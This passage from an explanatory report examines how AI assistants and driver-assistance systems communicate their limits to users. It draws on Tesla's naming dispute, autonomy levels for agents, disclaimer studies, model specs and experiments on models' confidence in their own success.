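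The experiment cannot separate the effect of the name from that of the photographs, wording and tone. Two surveys that Singer and Jenness cite come closer to isolating the name's effect. In one, people associated the name "Autopilot" with more automation than the names of other Level 2 systems. In the other, respondents were more likely to think it safe to do other things while using a system with that name. Noticing that a name exaggerates may not help much, since many AutonoDrive drivers did notice and the group still overrated the system.

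All 90 drivers had at least learned about the system's limits, but the hotel guest has only the card, which is like the AutonoDrive materials without the section on limits. Presentation may therefore matter more for secondhand users than it did for these drivers, though the experiment did not test that.

### California's case against Tesla's names

In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, accused Tesla of false advertising for calling its driver assistance systems "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Both systems need constant supervision. Tesla's website had also described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

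An administrative law judge agreed that the names were misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) reports that the department accepted the findings but reduced the penalties. The department put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would start. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

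Tesla discontinued its Autopilot product in January 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026). The following month, California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that the company had stopped using the name in its California marketing and would keep both licences. Tesla has nonetheless asked a state court to overturn the false advertising ruling against it, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. In its complaint, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*, Tesla says the department "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser.

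The case was about marketing, but a product's name reaches more people than the rest of its marketing. Someone who borrows a Tesla may never visit the company's website but will probably hear the owner use the name. An untrained borrower learns from "(Supervised)" in the name that somebody must watch the road. The word would probably do less to prevent the AutonoDrive drivers' mistake, since nearly all of them knew their role and overrated the car anyway.

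### Levels for AI agents

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as searching the web, running code or filling in forms. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developers designed it to work without the user's involvement, and names each level after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided | Control the user needs |
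|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | The agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do the work | The user can edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks for advice and preferences | The user can give detailed feedback |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or a step is risky | The user can approve or refuse consequential actions |
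| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can read its log | An emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy level as a design choice, separate from its ability. Their example is a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, which they follow through all five levels with the same model and tools. At Level 1, the user looks for reports while the agent suggests search terms and summarises what the user finds. At Level 3, the agent plans the research and asks which topics to explore further. At Level 5, it produces a finished report while the user can only watch or switch it off. A very capable agent can therefore operate at Level 1, and a much weaker one can operate at Level 5 if its task is simple.

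They also propose autonomy certificates. A developer would submit its agent to an outside body, such as a government agency or a non-profit, with evidence that the agent does not work above a certain level of autonomy. The body would run its own tests and, if satisfied, issue a digital document stating the highest level at which the agent may work in a particular setting. The developer would have to renew the certificate if it later changed the model, the prompts, the tools or the setting.

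Renewal would help secondhand users, who usually cannot tell when the system behind their assistant has changed. But Feng and colleagues designed the certificate mainly for developers, auditors and other agents, and would store it in the agent's metadata. The hotel guest would benefit only if the hotel read the certificate and put the relevant part on the card.

Feng and colleagues suggest working out an agent's level by first testing it with no human help. If it reaches a chosen success rate on a set of tasks, it counts as Level 5. Otherwise, the testers gradually help more, beginning with simple approvals, until it succeeds. This seems to make the level depend on ability again. A poor agent that never consults anyone would fail the first round and might get a lower level, even though its user has no say in what it does. The test also produces a success rate, which a certificate could state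 beside the level, at least for the tasks in the test.

### How others have used and criticised the levels

Several 2026 papers use these levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts them to help organisations rate the risk of agents they build themselves, and *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts them for regulated settings.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) is the widest application of autonomy levels, covering 30 prominent products. Most work across a range of levels, so a single grade would be wrong for much of what they do. In ChatGPT, for example, the same chat window can answer a question at Level 1 or act on websites at Level 4, and Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not expect a request to have real consequences.

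The findings on business software suggest that a purchaser and a secondhand user can encounter the same agent at different levels of autonomy. The person who sets up an agent chooses its triggers and rules by hand, often with some AI help, which puts the setup at Level 1 or 2. Once running, the agent often works at Levels 3 to 5, and an incoming email can trigger it without anyone's involvement. A manager who built the agent step by step may therefore remember a much more controllable system than the one colleagues deal with.

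Users can also change the autonomy level themselves. According to Anthropic data reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. More experienced users do so more often.

The most direct criticism comes from *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil. They object that Feng's levels provide no procedure for assessing an agent's ability or the possible consequences of giving it a certain level. They propose two grades, one for what the agent can do and one for what the organisation allows it to do. The first sets an upper bound on the second, and the organisation decides how much to allow within that bound, partly by asking whether mistakes can be undone. A command to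 an industrial chemical process, for example, is irreversible, unlike most changes a coding agent makes to stored code.

Two grades would also help secondhand users work out why a system refuses, which they often do not know. If the insurer's assistant had a high grade for ability and a low one for permission, an employee could guess that a refusal reflected company policy and ask a manager about it.

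Any scale also hides differences within a level. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies incidents from 2016 to 2026, sorts agents into only two levels of autonomy. Its high level includes both agents whose users approve a plan in advance and agents whose users see only a summary afterwards, though only users who approve the plan have a chance to stop a bad one.

A level number is no use to someone who doesn't know which scale it belongs to. *Data Agents* (2026) presents a scale from 0 to 5, modelled on the one for cars, while *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) has only three levels for medical agents. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses a scale by Mirsky on which a Level 3 agent must recognise when a task is beyond it and hand over to a person. Feng's Level 3 has no such requirement. The word "consultant" also refers to the user on Feng's scale, but to the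 AI on an older scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares with Feng's. A guest who read "Level 3: consultant" on a hotel card could easily mistake who the consultant was.

### Grading the insurer's assistant

Users can learn some things about a system from its autonomy level, but not everything. The insurer's assistant is Level 1 on Feng's scale because the claims handler decides which claim to work on and what to ask, the assistant does nothing until then, and its letters go out only if the handler sends them. A handler who knows the assistant is Level 1 knows that checking the letters is their job.

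The assistant's autonomy level would be the same whether 2 or 20 of every 100 drafts contained a mistake. It also would not show that most of the mistakes were about flood exclusions, or that the assistant could not search a certain folder.

The missing error rate matters more as the level rises. Suppose ten of every 100 drafts are wrong, and the insurer moves the assistant to Level 4. It now sends letters by itself and asks for approval only before refusing a claim, which happens in 20 cases out of 100. If mistakes are equally common in both kinds of letter, eight of the ten wrong letters go out without the handler seeing them. In general:

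wrong letters nobody sees = number of letters × error rate × share sent without review

The handler can roughly judge the last of these quantities from the autonomy level, but also needs the error rate to know how worried to be. If two drafts in every 100 were wrong, fewer than two bad letters per 100 drafts would go out unseen.

Review also helps only if the handler can spot the mistakes. The employee in the earlier example accepted 90% of wrong answers. At that rate, nine of the ten wrong letters would still go out at Level 1, where the handler has a chance to catch every mistake, compared with 9.8 at Level 4.

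Autonomy levels fit the hotel even less well, because they divide the work only between the user and the agent. The front desk staff decide about late checkouts, and the guest could not learn that from any level on Feng's scale.

### Whether standing disclaimers change what people do

A standing disclaimer is a general notice, such as "AI can make mistakes", that appears whatever the user asks. Unlike an autonomy level, it mentions errors, but it doesn't indicate how common they are or where to expect them.

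Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer on 400 people. Each participant answered two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many beans were in each of two jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from the language model GPT-4o, which could be good or bad. One group saw the plain advice. The others saw advice with a disclaimer, advice with the model's low-confidence words highlighted, or advice that implied an answer without stating it.

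These changes reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people rely less on the advice even when it was good. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. So a disclaimer can help, but these participants had already worked out their own answers and could compare the advice with them, which the parent asking about her tablets may not be able to do.

Other studies are less encouraging about general warnings. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research relevant to AI that organisations offer to customers, patients and employees, many of whom are secondhand users. They concluded that general warnings are among the easiest measures to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment they describe, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical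 students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

Part of the explanation may be that a general warning helps with only the first of three steps that Blanchard and colleagues distinguish: suspecting an answer, checking it and deciding whether to act on it. Even if a warning makes people suspicious, they still have to choose which answers to check and find a way to check them. Information about where a system tends to fail looks more promising. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues review, it helped people notice errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three areas.

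A disclaimer could increase trust. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) surveyed 52 people, and some took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. One said it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. The survey is too small to show how common this reaction is, and one of its main measures looks unreliable. Even when a text had no disclaimer, people rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.40 for the highest-rated version.

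### Notices that people stop seeing

People often stop noticing a repeated warning, which psychologists call habituation. This probably happens with a notice under every AI answer too, but there is little direct evidence. Todkar suggests that habituation explains why a banner above texts about AI had so little influence. Texts with the banner had an average rating of 3.11, practically the same as the 3.12 for AI texts without a disclaimer. But each participant saw only about ten texts, and Bo's participants got advice on only four questions. To measure habituation, researchers would have to follow an assistant's users for weeks.

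Habituation would also affect some secondhand users more than others. The claims handler may see the same notice thousands of times a year, while the hotel guest sees it once or twice, so for the guest it matters more whether the notice contains anything useful.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

Models sometimes include disclaimers in their answers as well, but Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* that this had become much rarer. They put 500 medical questions, based on what people search for online, to models released from 2022 to 2025, asking each question three times. They counted answers in which the model said it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

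| Release year of the models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The decline is probably real, but the yearly averages make it look smoother than it was. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%, so a secondhand user's chance of seeing one could depend on which model the purchaser or deployer had picked. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, which may be more useful than a statement that the model is not a doctor. They used the models through programming interfaces, so their count also leaves out any notice that a company displays in its own app.

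They reported a similar fall for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their own results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which included disclaimers in 26–69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. A simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%.

*Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested three models on hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy and found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers, 76.8% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's and 60.0% of Claude's. These rates are far higher than those Sharma and colleagues found when they tested versions of GPT-4o on mammograms, which were between 0% and 11.7%. The two studies used different images and prompts, and may have defined a disclaimer differently. A disclaimer rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers asked and counted.

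Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the question is. Adapting the disclaimer is probably more valuable than including one every time. In their data, disclaimers were rarest in answers about the safety of medicines, at 2.5%, and appeared in only 4.8% of answers about emergencies. Wrong answers to these questions can do serious harm, though the experiments on reliance suggest that a general disclaimer might not have changed much.

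### What labels are good for

Labels cost almost nothing, and the employee sees the same words as the manager who bought the system. They are visible before the first request without anyone having to click on anything, which matters because few drivers in the AAA survey looked at optional teaching material. Labels also don't depend on the system detecting its own mistakes.

A label that is the same on right and wrong answers cannot help anyone tell them apart. It can also go out of date when the vendor replaces the model. A company might use it mainly to protect itself, although Blanchard and colleagues cite the Air Canada ruling as a sign that a disclaimer offers limited legal protection.

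These objections are weakest when the limit is fixed. The companion device never detects falls, so its maker could print that on the device, where the parent would see it even if her daughter never mentioned it. The hotel's card could read "Ask for anything. The front desk decides on late checkouts." Both would be more useful than a notice that AI can make mistakes, because the parent would know to get a pendant alarm and the guest would know to call the front desk.

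The insurer has a harder problem, because its assistant is usually right. If someone measured where it goes wrong, a label could warn staff that it often misses exclusions in flood policies. Even then, a handler with a flood claim would know to check the assistant's answer, but not whether it was wrong.

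## What a system should say about its limits during use

Unlike a label, an AI assistant can mention a limit when it affects someone's request. A claims handler asking about a flood policy could get a warning that a colleague asking about a simple motor policy would not. The experiments on hedging suggest that such warnings help only if they direct people to the doubtful answers.

Good self-description should pass four tests:

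1. It is true of this deployment. The same language model may be able to book a table in one hotel and have no link to the restaurant in another.
2. It bears on the user's next decision. A guest who wants blankets does not need to know when the model's training ended.
3. It comes before the user relies on the answer. A warning about exclusions is of little use once the handler has sent the letter.
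4. It names what to do instead, such as opening the policy or ringing the front desk.

Air Canada's chatbot could have passed all four by telling Jake Moffatt, before he booked, to follow the refund rule on the linked page rather than the chatbot's summary of it.

Choosing when to mention a limit is hardest when people rely on a system without asking it anything. The parent may stop taking her phone into the bathroom without ever asking whether her companion device would notice a fall. The device then has to mention the limit at another time, such as during their first conversation or when she says she feels unsteady.

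### Generic hedges and specific statements

| Situation | Generic hedge | Specific statement |
|---|---|---|
| The employee asks for a summary of a flood policy | "AI can make mistakes. Please verify important information." | "I often miss exclusions in flood policies. Read the exclusions page before you reply to the customer." |
| The parent says she feels unsteady | "I'm only an AI, so I may not always be able to help." | "I can't tell if you fall, and I can't call an ambulance. Please keep your phone with you." |
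| The guest asks for a late checkout | "I'll do my best, but I can't guarantee anything." | "I can't approve a late checkout. The front desk can, if you dial 0." |

The hedges are all true, and a deployer can add them without learning anything about the system. They fail the second and fourth tests because they give the user no reason to treat this request differently from any other, and nothing useful to do about it.

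The specific statements take more work. Someone at the hotel has to state in the system prompt that only the front desk approves late checkouts, and someone at the insurer has to measure where the summaries go wrong. A specific statement can also become false. If the hotel later lets the assistant approve checkouts before noon, guests told the old rule will go to the front desk unnecessarily. A vague statement like "I can't guarantee anything" never goes out of date. Deployers who won't keep the facts current may do better with a few statements about limits that seldom change.

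### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That value gives some support to the fourth test, since a guest who hears only a refusal has not learned how to get a late checkout.

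The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant to be explicit when it can't fulfil an instruction, and then to follow the remaining instructions or, if there is no way to proceed, refuse (OpenAI, 2025). This rule also refers to a separate section on privileged information, so the assistant might sometimes have to say less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 rule is probably still a fair guide. Mowshowitz's main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

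Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may withhold the reason for a restriction, as in the airline example, but should still tell the user that it can't discuss the subject.

These rules give deployers a lot of freedom. In the 2025 text, OpenAI explained that it gave developers this freedom because it trusted that those who restricted their users too much would be less competitive. That reasoning works for people who can switch to another product, but the insurance employee can't, and the insurer may renew the contract without hearing that staff found the assistant's refusals baffling.

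In the same text, OpenAI promised users of its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, insight into the important rules behind the model's behaviour. It encouraged outside developers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to offer the same, but did not require it. It added that users could always get a transparent experience from its consumer products. But the employee could not use a personal ChatGPT account to find out what the insurer's system prompt forbids.

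Some limits arise only during a conversation, so no manual or label could warn of them. OpenAI explained that a ChatGPT conversation can grow too long for the model to process, so the software cuts part of it, usually the older messages. The user may not know that anything was cut or what remains. If an insurer's assistant worked the same way, a handler who pasted in a policy at nine could ask about it at eleven and get an answer based on half of it. If the assistant could detect the cut, it could say "I no longer have the first part of the policy, so please paste it again", which would pass all four tests.

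A written rule is also only an aim, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect its Model Spec. Developers can ask models to describe themselves accurately, but how accurately models can do so is a separate question.

### A list of limits or a clear role

Even a perfectly accurate assistant would have to choose between listing its limits and explaining what the user has to do. *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023) compared these two approaches for drivers.

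The thesis began with the survey of owners and non-owners described earlier, on whether people who know a system's limits trust it less. Among people who had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping, those who were better at telling the systems' real abilities from imaginary ones trusted them less, and people with less trust were less inclined to do other things while driving with them. Among owners, knowledge had no significant effect on trust, but their sample was much smaller, and for adaptive cruise control the estimated effect was still more than half as large as for non-owners. The survey is therefore weak evidence that knowledge stops affecting trust once people have experience.

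For the second study, DeGuzman made two training videos, each about eight minutes long. Both began by explaining what the two features do and what their sensors can detect. One then went through 41 situations in which the features may not work, 20 for adaptive cruise control and 21 for lane keeping. The other showed only two situations, a slower car cutting in and a stretch of road with missing lane markings. It showed two versions of each. In the first, the driver was looking at a phone and crashed. In the second, the driver was watching the road and took over in time.

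Sixty-two Canadian drivers each watched one of the videos online. About half had used both features at least five times, and the rest had never used either. They watched 16 dashcam clips before the video, straight after it and at least four weeks later, and described what they would do if both features were on. The driver needed to take over in half of the clips.

The long list did not make people better at spotting limits. On a questionnaire about when the features would work, the two groups were about equally good at telling real limits from imaginary ones. They also did not differ significantly in how well they identified the clips that needed a takeover. Newcomers improved on the clips after either video and kept the improvement, while experienced drivers' performance did not change.

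The list did make people more cautious for a time. Right after the video, those who had seen 41 limits were more inclined than the other group to take control, whether or not the clip required it. Some weeks later, that difference was no longer significant. The group shown 41 limits also reported less trust in the features in clips where the features would have worked. But that comparison includes ratings from before the video, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

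A list of limits can also lead people to assume that anything missing from it is safe. Two newcomers who saw the list said they would feel more comfortable with distractions in situations where they now expected the system to work, and one compared such a situation to a green light. Three people who saw the other video reasoned similarly, saying they would do more while driving because the features did some of the work.

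DeGuzman's third study put drivers in a simulator, where a monitoring system reminded everyone to keep their eyes on the road. Some drivers had training on limits, some on their own role, and some had none. Even with the reminders, drivers trained on their role took fewer long glances at a distracting task and took over sooner when a conflict was developing, but training on limits had no such benefit.

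This favours telling people their role, but the role video also taught limits. It covered the sensors and showed in detail two failures and how an attentive driver responded to them. Of the participants whose interest in the features had not changed, 14 who saw the role video mentioned learning about the sensors' limits, compared with one who saw the list. The experiments may therefore show that people learn more from two limits with a clear response to each than from 41 limits without clear responses.

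Other research that DeGuzman reviews suggests that knowing a system's specific limits can help drivers. In a simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, drivers who knew that adaptive cruise control does not react to stationary vehicles took over sooner when they met one. In another, by Carney, Gaspar and Horrey, people trained from an owner's manual took over faster than people with six months' experience of the feature. But when Victor and colleagues taught drivers a system's limits in a classroom and reminded them on the test track to watch the road, 30% still hit an inflatable car.

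None of this training happened during the drive. The closest evidence on how systems should describe themselves during use comes from dashboard displays. DeGuzman describes experiments in which drivers took over faster when a display showed how reliable the automation was, or how close it was to its limits. Drivers got this information when it affected what they should do next, so they did not have to remember a list.

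A driver's role also carries over only partly to AI assistants. A driver can already see the road, so following an instruction to "keep watching" takes almost no effort. A claims handler who is told "you are responsible for every letter" has to read each policy, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save. If the insurer allows no time for this, telling handlers they are responsible mainly determines who gets blamed.

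Suppose the assistant summarises 100 policies, 20 of which are flood policies. It makes a mistake in ten of the summaries, and eight of those ten are for flood policies. Checking a summary takes six minutes and always reveals any mistake in it.

| What the handler does | Time spent | Mistakes found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every summary | 10 hours | 10 |
| Checks 20 at random, after a generic hedge | 2 hours | 2 |
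| Checks the 20 flood policies, after a specific statement | 2 hours | 8 |

The specific statement makes the same two hours four times as useful. It still leaves two mistakes in the other 80 summaries, and a handler who assumes that summaries without a warning are correct will miss them. It is therefore probably best to explain the user's role briefly at the start, then state specific limits as they come up. The explanation should make clear that there may be mistakes even where the assistant gives no warning.

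### Hard cases

**The deployer forbids an explanation.** Suppose the insurer's system prompt bars the assistant from discussing claims under investigation for fraud and from explaining why. The assistant can still pass the four tests by saying "I can't help with this claim. Please ask your team leader." The employee needs to know that the assistant won't help and who will, but seldom needs the reason. An invented reason, such as "I can't find that claim", fails the first test and could send the employee looking for a missing file.

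If the claims under investigation are the only ones the assistant refuses to discuss, staff will soon work out that a refusal means an investigation. The insurer could have the assistant refer a wider group of claims to the team leader, so that a referral reveals less. This is somewhat less convenient, but it doesn't require the assistant to lie. An instruction to hide that any restriction exists is harder to defend, because the employee would then mistake an incomplete answer for a complete one.

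**The system cannot tell who is using it.** OpenAI noted that in applications other companies build on its models, the assistant cannot know whether there is a user distinct from the developer. The person talking to the hotel's device could be a guest, a guest's child or a manager testing it. This usually matters less than it seems, because the request shows what the person is about to decide. Anyone who asks for a late checkout needs to know that the front desk decides. Saying so could keep a guest from missing a train, and it takes only a few seconds of a manager's time if the manager already knew.

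Who is asking matters more when people in very different positions could ask the same question. A mother or her visiting nurse might ask about the maximum dose of a painkiller. Newsroom America reports that the new Model Spec has a subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. On a shared device, that context may come from someone else. If the daughter set up the companion device and asked it detailed questions about medicines, the device should not assume that her mother knows the answers.

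**The user has dementia.** Dementia often affects memory for recent events, so a parent who hears on Monday that the device can't detect a fall may have forgotten by Tuesday. To pass the third test, the device would have to repeat the statement whenever it matters, and to pass the fourth, it would have to give her an action she can complete in one step.

Suppose she asks whether she has taken her tablets. The device has a record of reminding her at eight, but not of what she did next. "Yes, at eight" could make her miss a dose, and "I don't know" could lead her to take a second one. A better reply would be, "I reminded you at eight, but I can't tell if you took them. Please ring your daughter before you take any." Even that works only if she still remembers the instruction when she reaches the phone. For someone in her position, the maker and the family should rely on words as little as possible.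 They could remove the limit, perhaps with a dispenser that releases one dose at a time, or make sure her daughter also knows about it.

Expert users still need to be told about the assistant's limits, but they need less guidance on what to do instead. A claims handler with 20 years' experience knows more about flood exclusions than the assistant does and doesn't need to be told where a policy lists them, but may have no idea how often the assistant misses them.

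People with long experience of a system may disregard a general statement about it that doesn't match what they have seen, even if the statement is correct. In DeGuzman's second study, six experienced drivers who saw the list said their attitude and interest were based on what they had already experienced. Experienced users are more likely to need information about the current case, such as "I searched the main policy but not the 2026 amendments."

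Suppose an employee at an insurance company asks the AI assistant to estimate a settlement. The underlying model could do this, but the company has forbidden it. "I can't estimate settlements" is ambiguous, and many people would take it to mean that the software lacks the ability. "The company doesn't allow me to estimate settlements, but your team leader can" gives the real reason and directs the employee to the right person.

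The ambiguous wording seems more likely than an open admission of the ban to lead employees to paste the claim into a personal chatbot. An employee who thinks the tool lacks an ability has an innocent reason to try a better tool, while one who is told about the company's rule knows that this would break it. Some employees will still get around a ban they know about, as an employer might worry.

### Ignored caveats, underuse and intrusive questions

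If an assistant mentioned a limit in every reply, people would probably overlook the warnings as easily as they overlook a banner. The second test should prevent most of this. In the insurance example, the flood warning appears on 20 summaries out of 100, and 12 of those 20 are correct, which is a fairly high rate of false alarms. A handler who has checked five correct summaries in a row may stop checking. The insurer could lower the rate by finding out which flood policies lead to wrong summaries.

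Developers also have a commercial reason to cut caveats. OpenAI said a March 2026 update to one of its ChatGPT models reduced unnecessary caveats that interrupt a conversation. Cutting caveats is compatible with better self-description if the ones removed are generic. To check that, a developer has to count useful warnings separately, because the total number of caveats would fall whether the ones removed were generic or useful.

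DeGuzman's results give some support to the worry that telling people about limits puts them off. Straight after training, 44% of the newcomers who saw the list (seven people) were less interested in using the features than before, compared with 13% in each of the other groups. Each group had only about 15 people. DeGuzman found no significant link between interest and either the type of video or earlier experience, but did not single out the newcomers who saw the list in those tests. In interviews, people who saw the list most often complained that there were too many limits, which may explain the drop.

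Those newcomers heard about 41 limits in one sitting, before they had experienced any benefit. An assistant that mentions one limit during a task, with a way around it, is less likely to discourage people from using it for other things. DeGuzman also cites a study by Zheng, Mason and colleagues in which drivers used adaptive cruise control more when basic training also explained their role. Warnings are also meant to reduce some use, so an employee who stops asking for flood summaries but still uses the assistant for motor policies has understood the warning correctly.

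The remaining objection is that an assistant can tailor its statements only by asking people about themselves. A guest doesn't expect a bedside speaker to ask about their education, and a question about memory problems could humiliate the parent. Employees have a further reason to object, because they can't see the assistant's settings and don't know whether a manager can read the conversation. "Are you new to flood claims?" is a harmless question from a colleague, but it is risky to answer when software asks it, because the software may keep a record of the answer.

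The assistant usually doesn't need to ask people about themselves. It can ask about the task, such as whether the letter is going to a customer or only into the file, since that determines how much a missed exclusion matters. It can also word the statement of its limits so that anyone can use it, as with the late checkout. A personal question seems justified only when the answer would change what the person should do next and isn't clear from the task. If the parent asks whether a cold remedy is safe for her, the assistant has a reason to ask what else she takes. It should explain why it is asking, and if she prefers not to answer, it can suggest that she ask a pharmacist.

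## What AI systems know and claim about their own abilities

The insurer in the flood-policy example had measured where its assistant makes mistakes. Few deployers will do that, and most would rather have the assistant decide when to give a warning. This can fail in three ways. The model may have no information about which tasks it will fail. It may have that information but leave it out of its replies. Or it may be wrong about its deployment, for example by offering to call the front desk when it has no access to a phone.

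A model "knows" a limit in this sense if something in it differs reliably between the tasks it will get right and those it will get wrong, whether or not the model is conscious.

### Predicting success before a task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested in-advance confidence, a model's estimate of its chance of success before it starts a task. They used 1,140 short Python programming tasks from BigCodeBench, a public test set. For each task, they asked the model how likely it was to write correct code in a single attempt, and warned that a wrong prediction could lead to a "very costly mistake". Separately, they had the same model do the task and checked whether it succeeded.

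All the models, which came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families, predicted more successes than they achieved. Among the Claude models, the gap shrank steadily as general ability rose, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

Some of these models can reason at length, out of the user's sight, before they reply. The researchers switched that off because a model could otherwise solve the whole task in its hidden reasoning before giving its estimate. As a result, the experiment did not test the models as many people use them.

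### Overconfidence and discrimination

Overconfidence is one of two ways such estimates can be poor. Suppose the insurer's assistant estimates its chance of getting each of five summaries right.

| Summary | Estimated chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Right |
| B | 85% | Wrong |
| C | 80% | Right |
| D | 70% | Right |
| E | 60% | Wrong |

The estimates average 77%, but only 60% of the summaries are right, so the assistant is overconfident by 17 percentage points.

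Its discrimination is a separate matter. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which DeGuzman and Donmez also used for drivers. It can be worked out by comparing every right summary with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right one has the higher estimate + ½ × ties) / all pairs

Three right summaries and two wrong ones make six pairs. The right summary has the higher estimate in four of them, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

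If the insurer subtracted 17 points from every estimate, the overconfidence would disappear, but the AUROC would still be 0.67 because the order of the estimates would not change. A deployer that has measured overconfidence can correct it with arithmetic, but improving discrimination requires better information. Discrimination also matters more than overconfidence to a claims handler who has time to check only some of the summaries. A handler who checked only D and E, which have the lowest estimates, would find one mistake and miss the other.

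Most of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested did better than chance at predicting which coding tasks they would solve. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones predicted better, though most still scored below several Llama and GPT models. The study had no human comparison group, but it cites earlier work by Cash and colleagues on trivia and hand-drawn pictures, in which models were usually at least as good as people at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. An employee asked to predict their own mistakes might therefore do no better.

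### Contracts that pay or cost a dollar

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts to write a piece of code. An accepted contract paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. A declined one paid nothing. Half of the tasks were ones the model could do and half were ones it could not, so the average profit per contract, in dollars, was

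profit = ½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted) − ½ × (share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would make nothing on average. A model that could perfectly predict its success would make 50 cents per contract, and one that accepted 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones would make 20 cents.

After each accepted contract, the model received the result and its running total, and all earlier contracts stayed in the conversation. The researchers also instructed it to treat any failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence. They ran 512 series, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

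By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed and earned approximately nothing. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more at the end of the series than at the start. But every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time, even after a series in which it could do only half of the tasks.

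The higher profits came mainly from accepting fewer contracts, and hardly at all from better discrimination. A model that accepts almost every contract gains nothing from being able to rank tasks, because even its lowest estimates are high enough for it to accept. The ranking starts to increase profits once the model becomes more selective.

The researchers also compared the models' decisions with their estimates. If a model puts its chance of success at p, it should expect to make p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars, which is positive when p is above 50%. The models mostly accepted contracts when their estimated chance of success was above some consistent threshold, and were somewhat risk-averse. Their estimates were too high, but their decisions made sense given those estimates, which is some evidence that a model's stated estimates are connected to what it does.

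People seldom give the claims assistant feedback like this, such as telling it that a summary missed an exclusion, and its next conversation may start with no record of the last one. An insurer could supply a record by adding a summary of past successes and failures to the assistant's instructions. Barkan and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Fang and colleagues that used this method to improve calibration.

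### Confidence during long tasks

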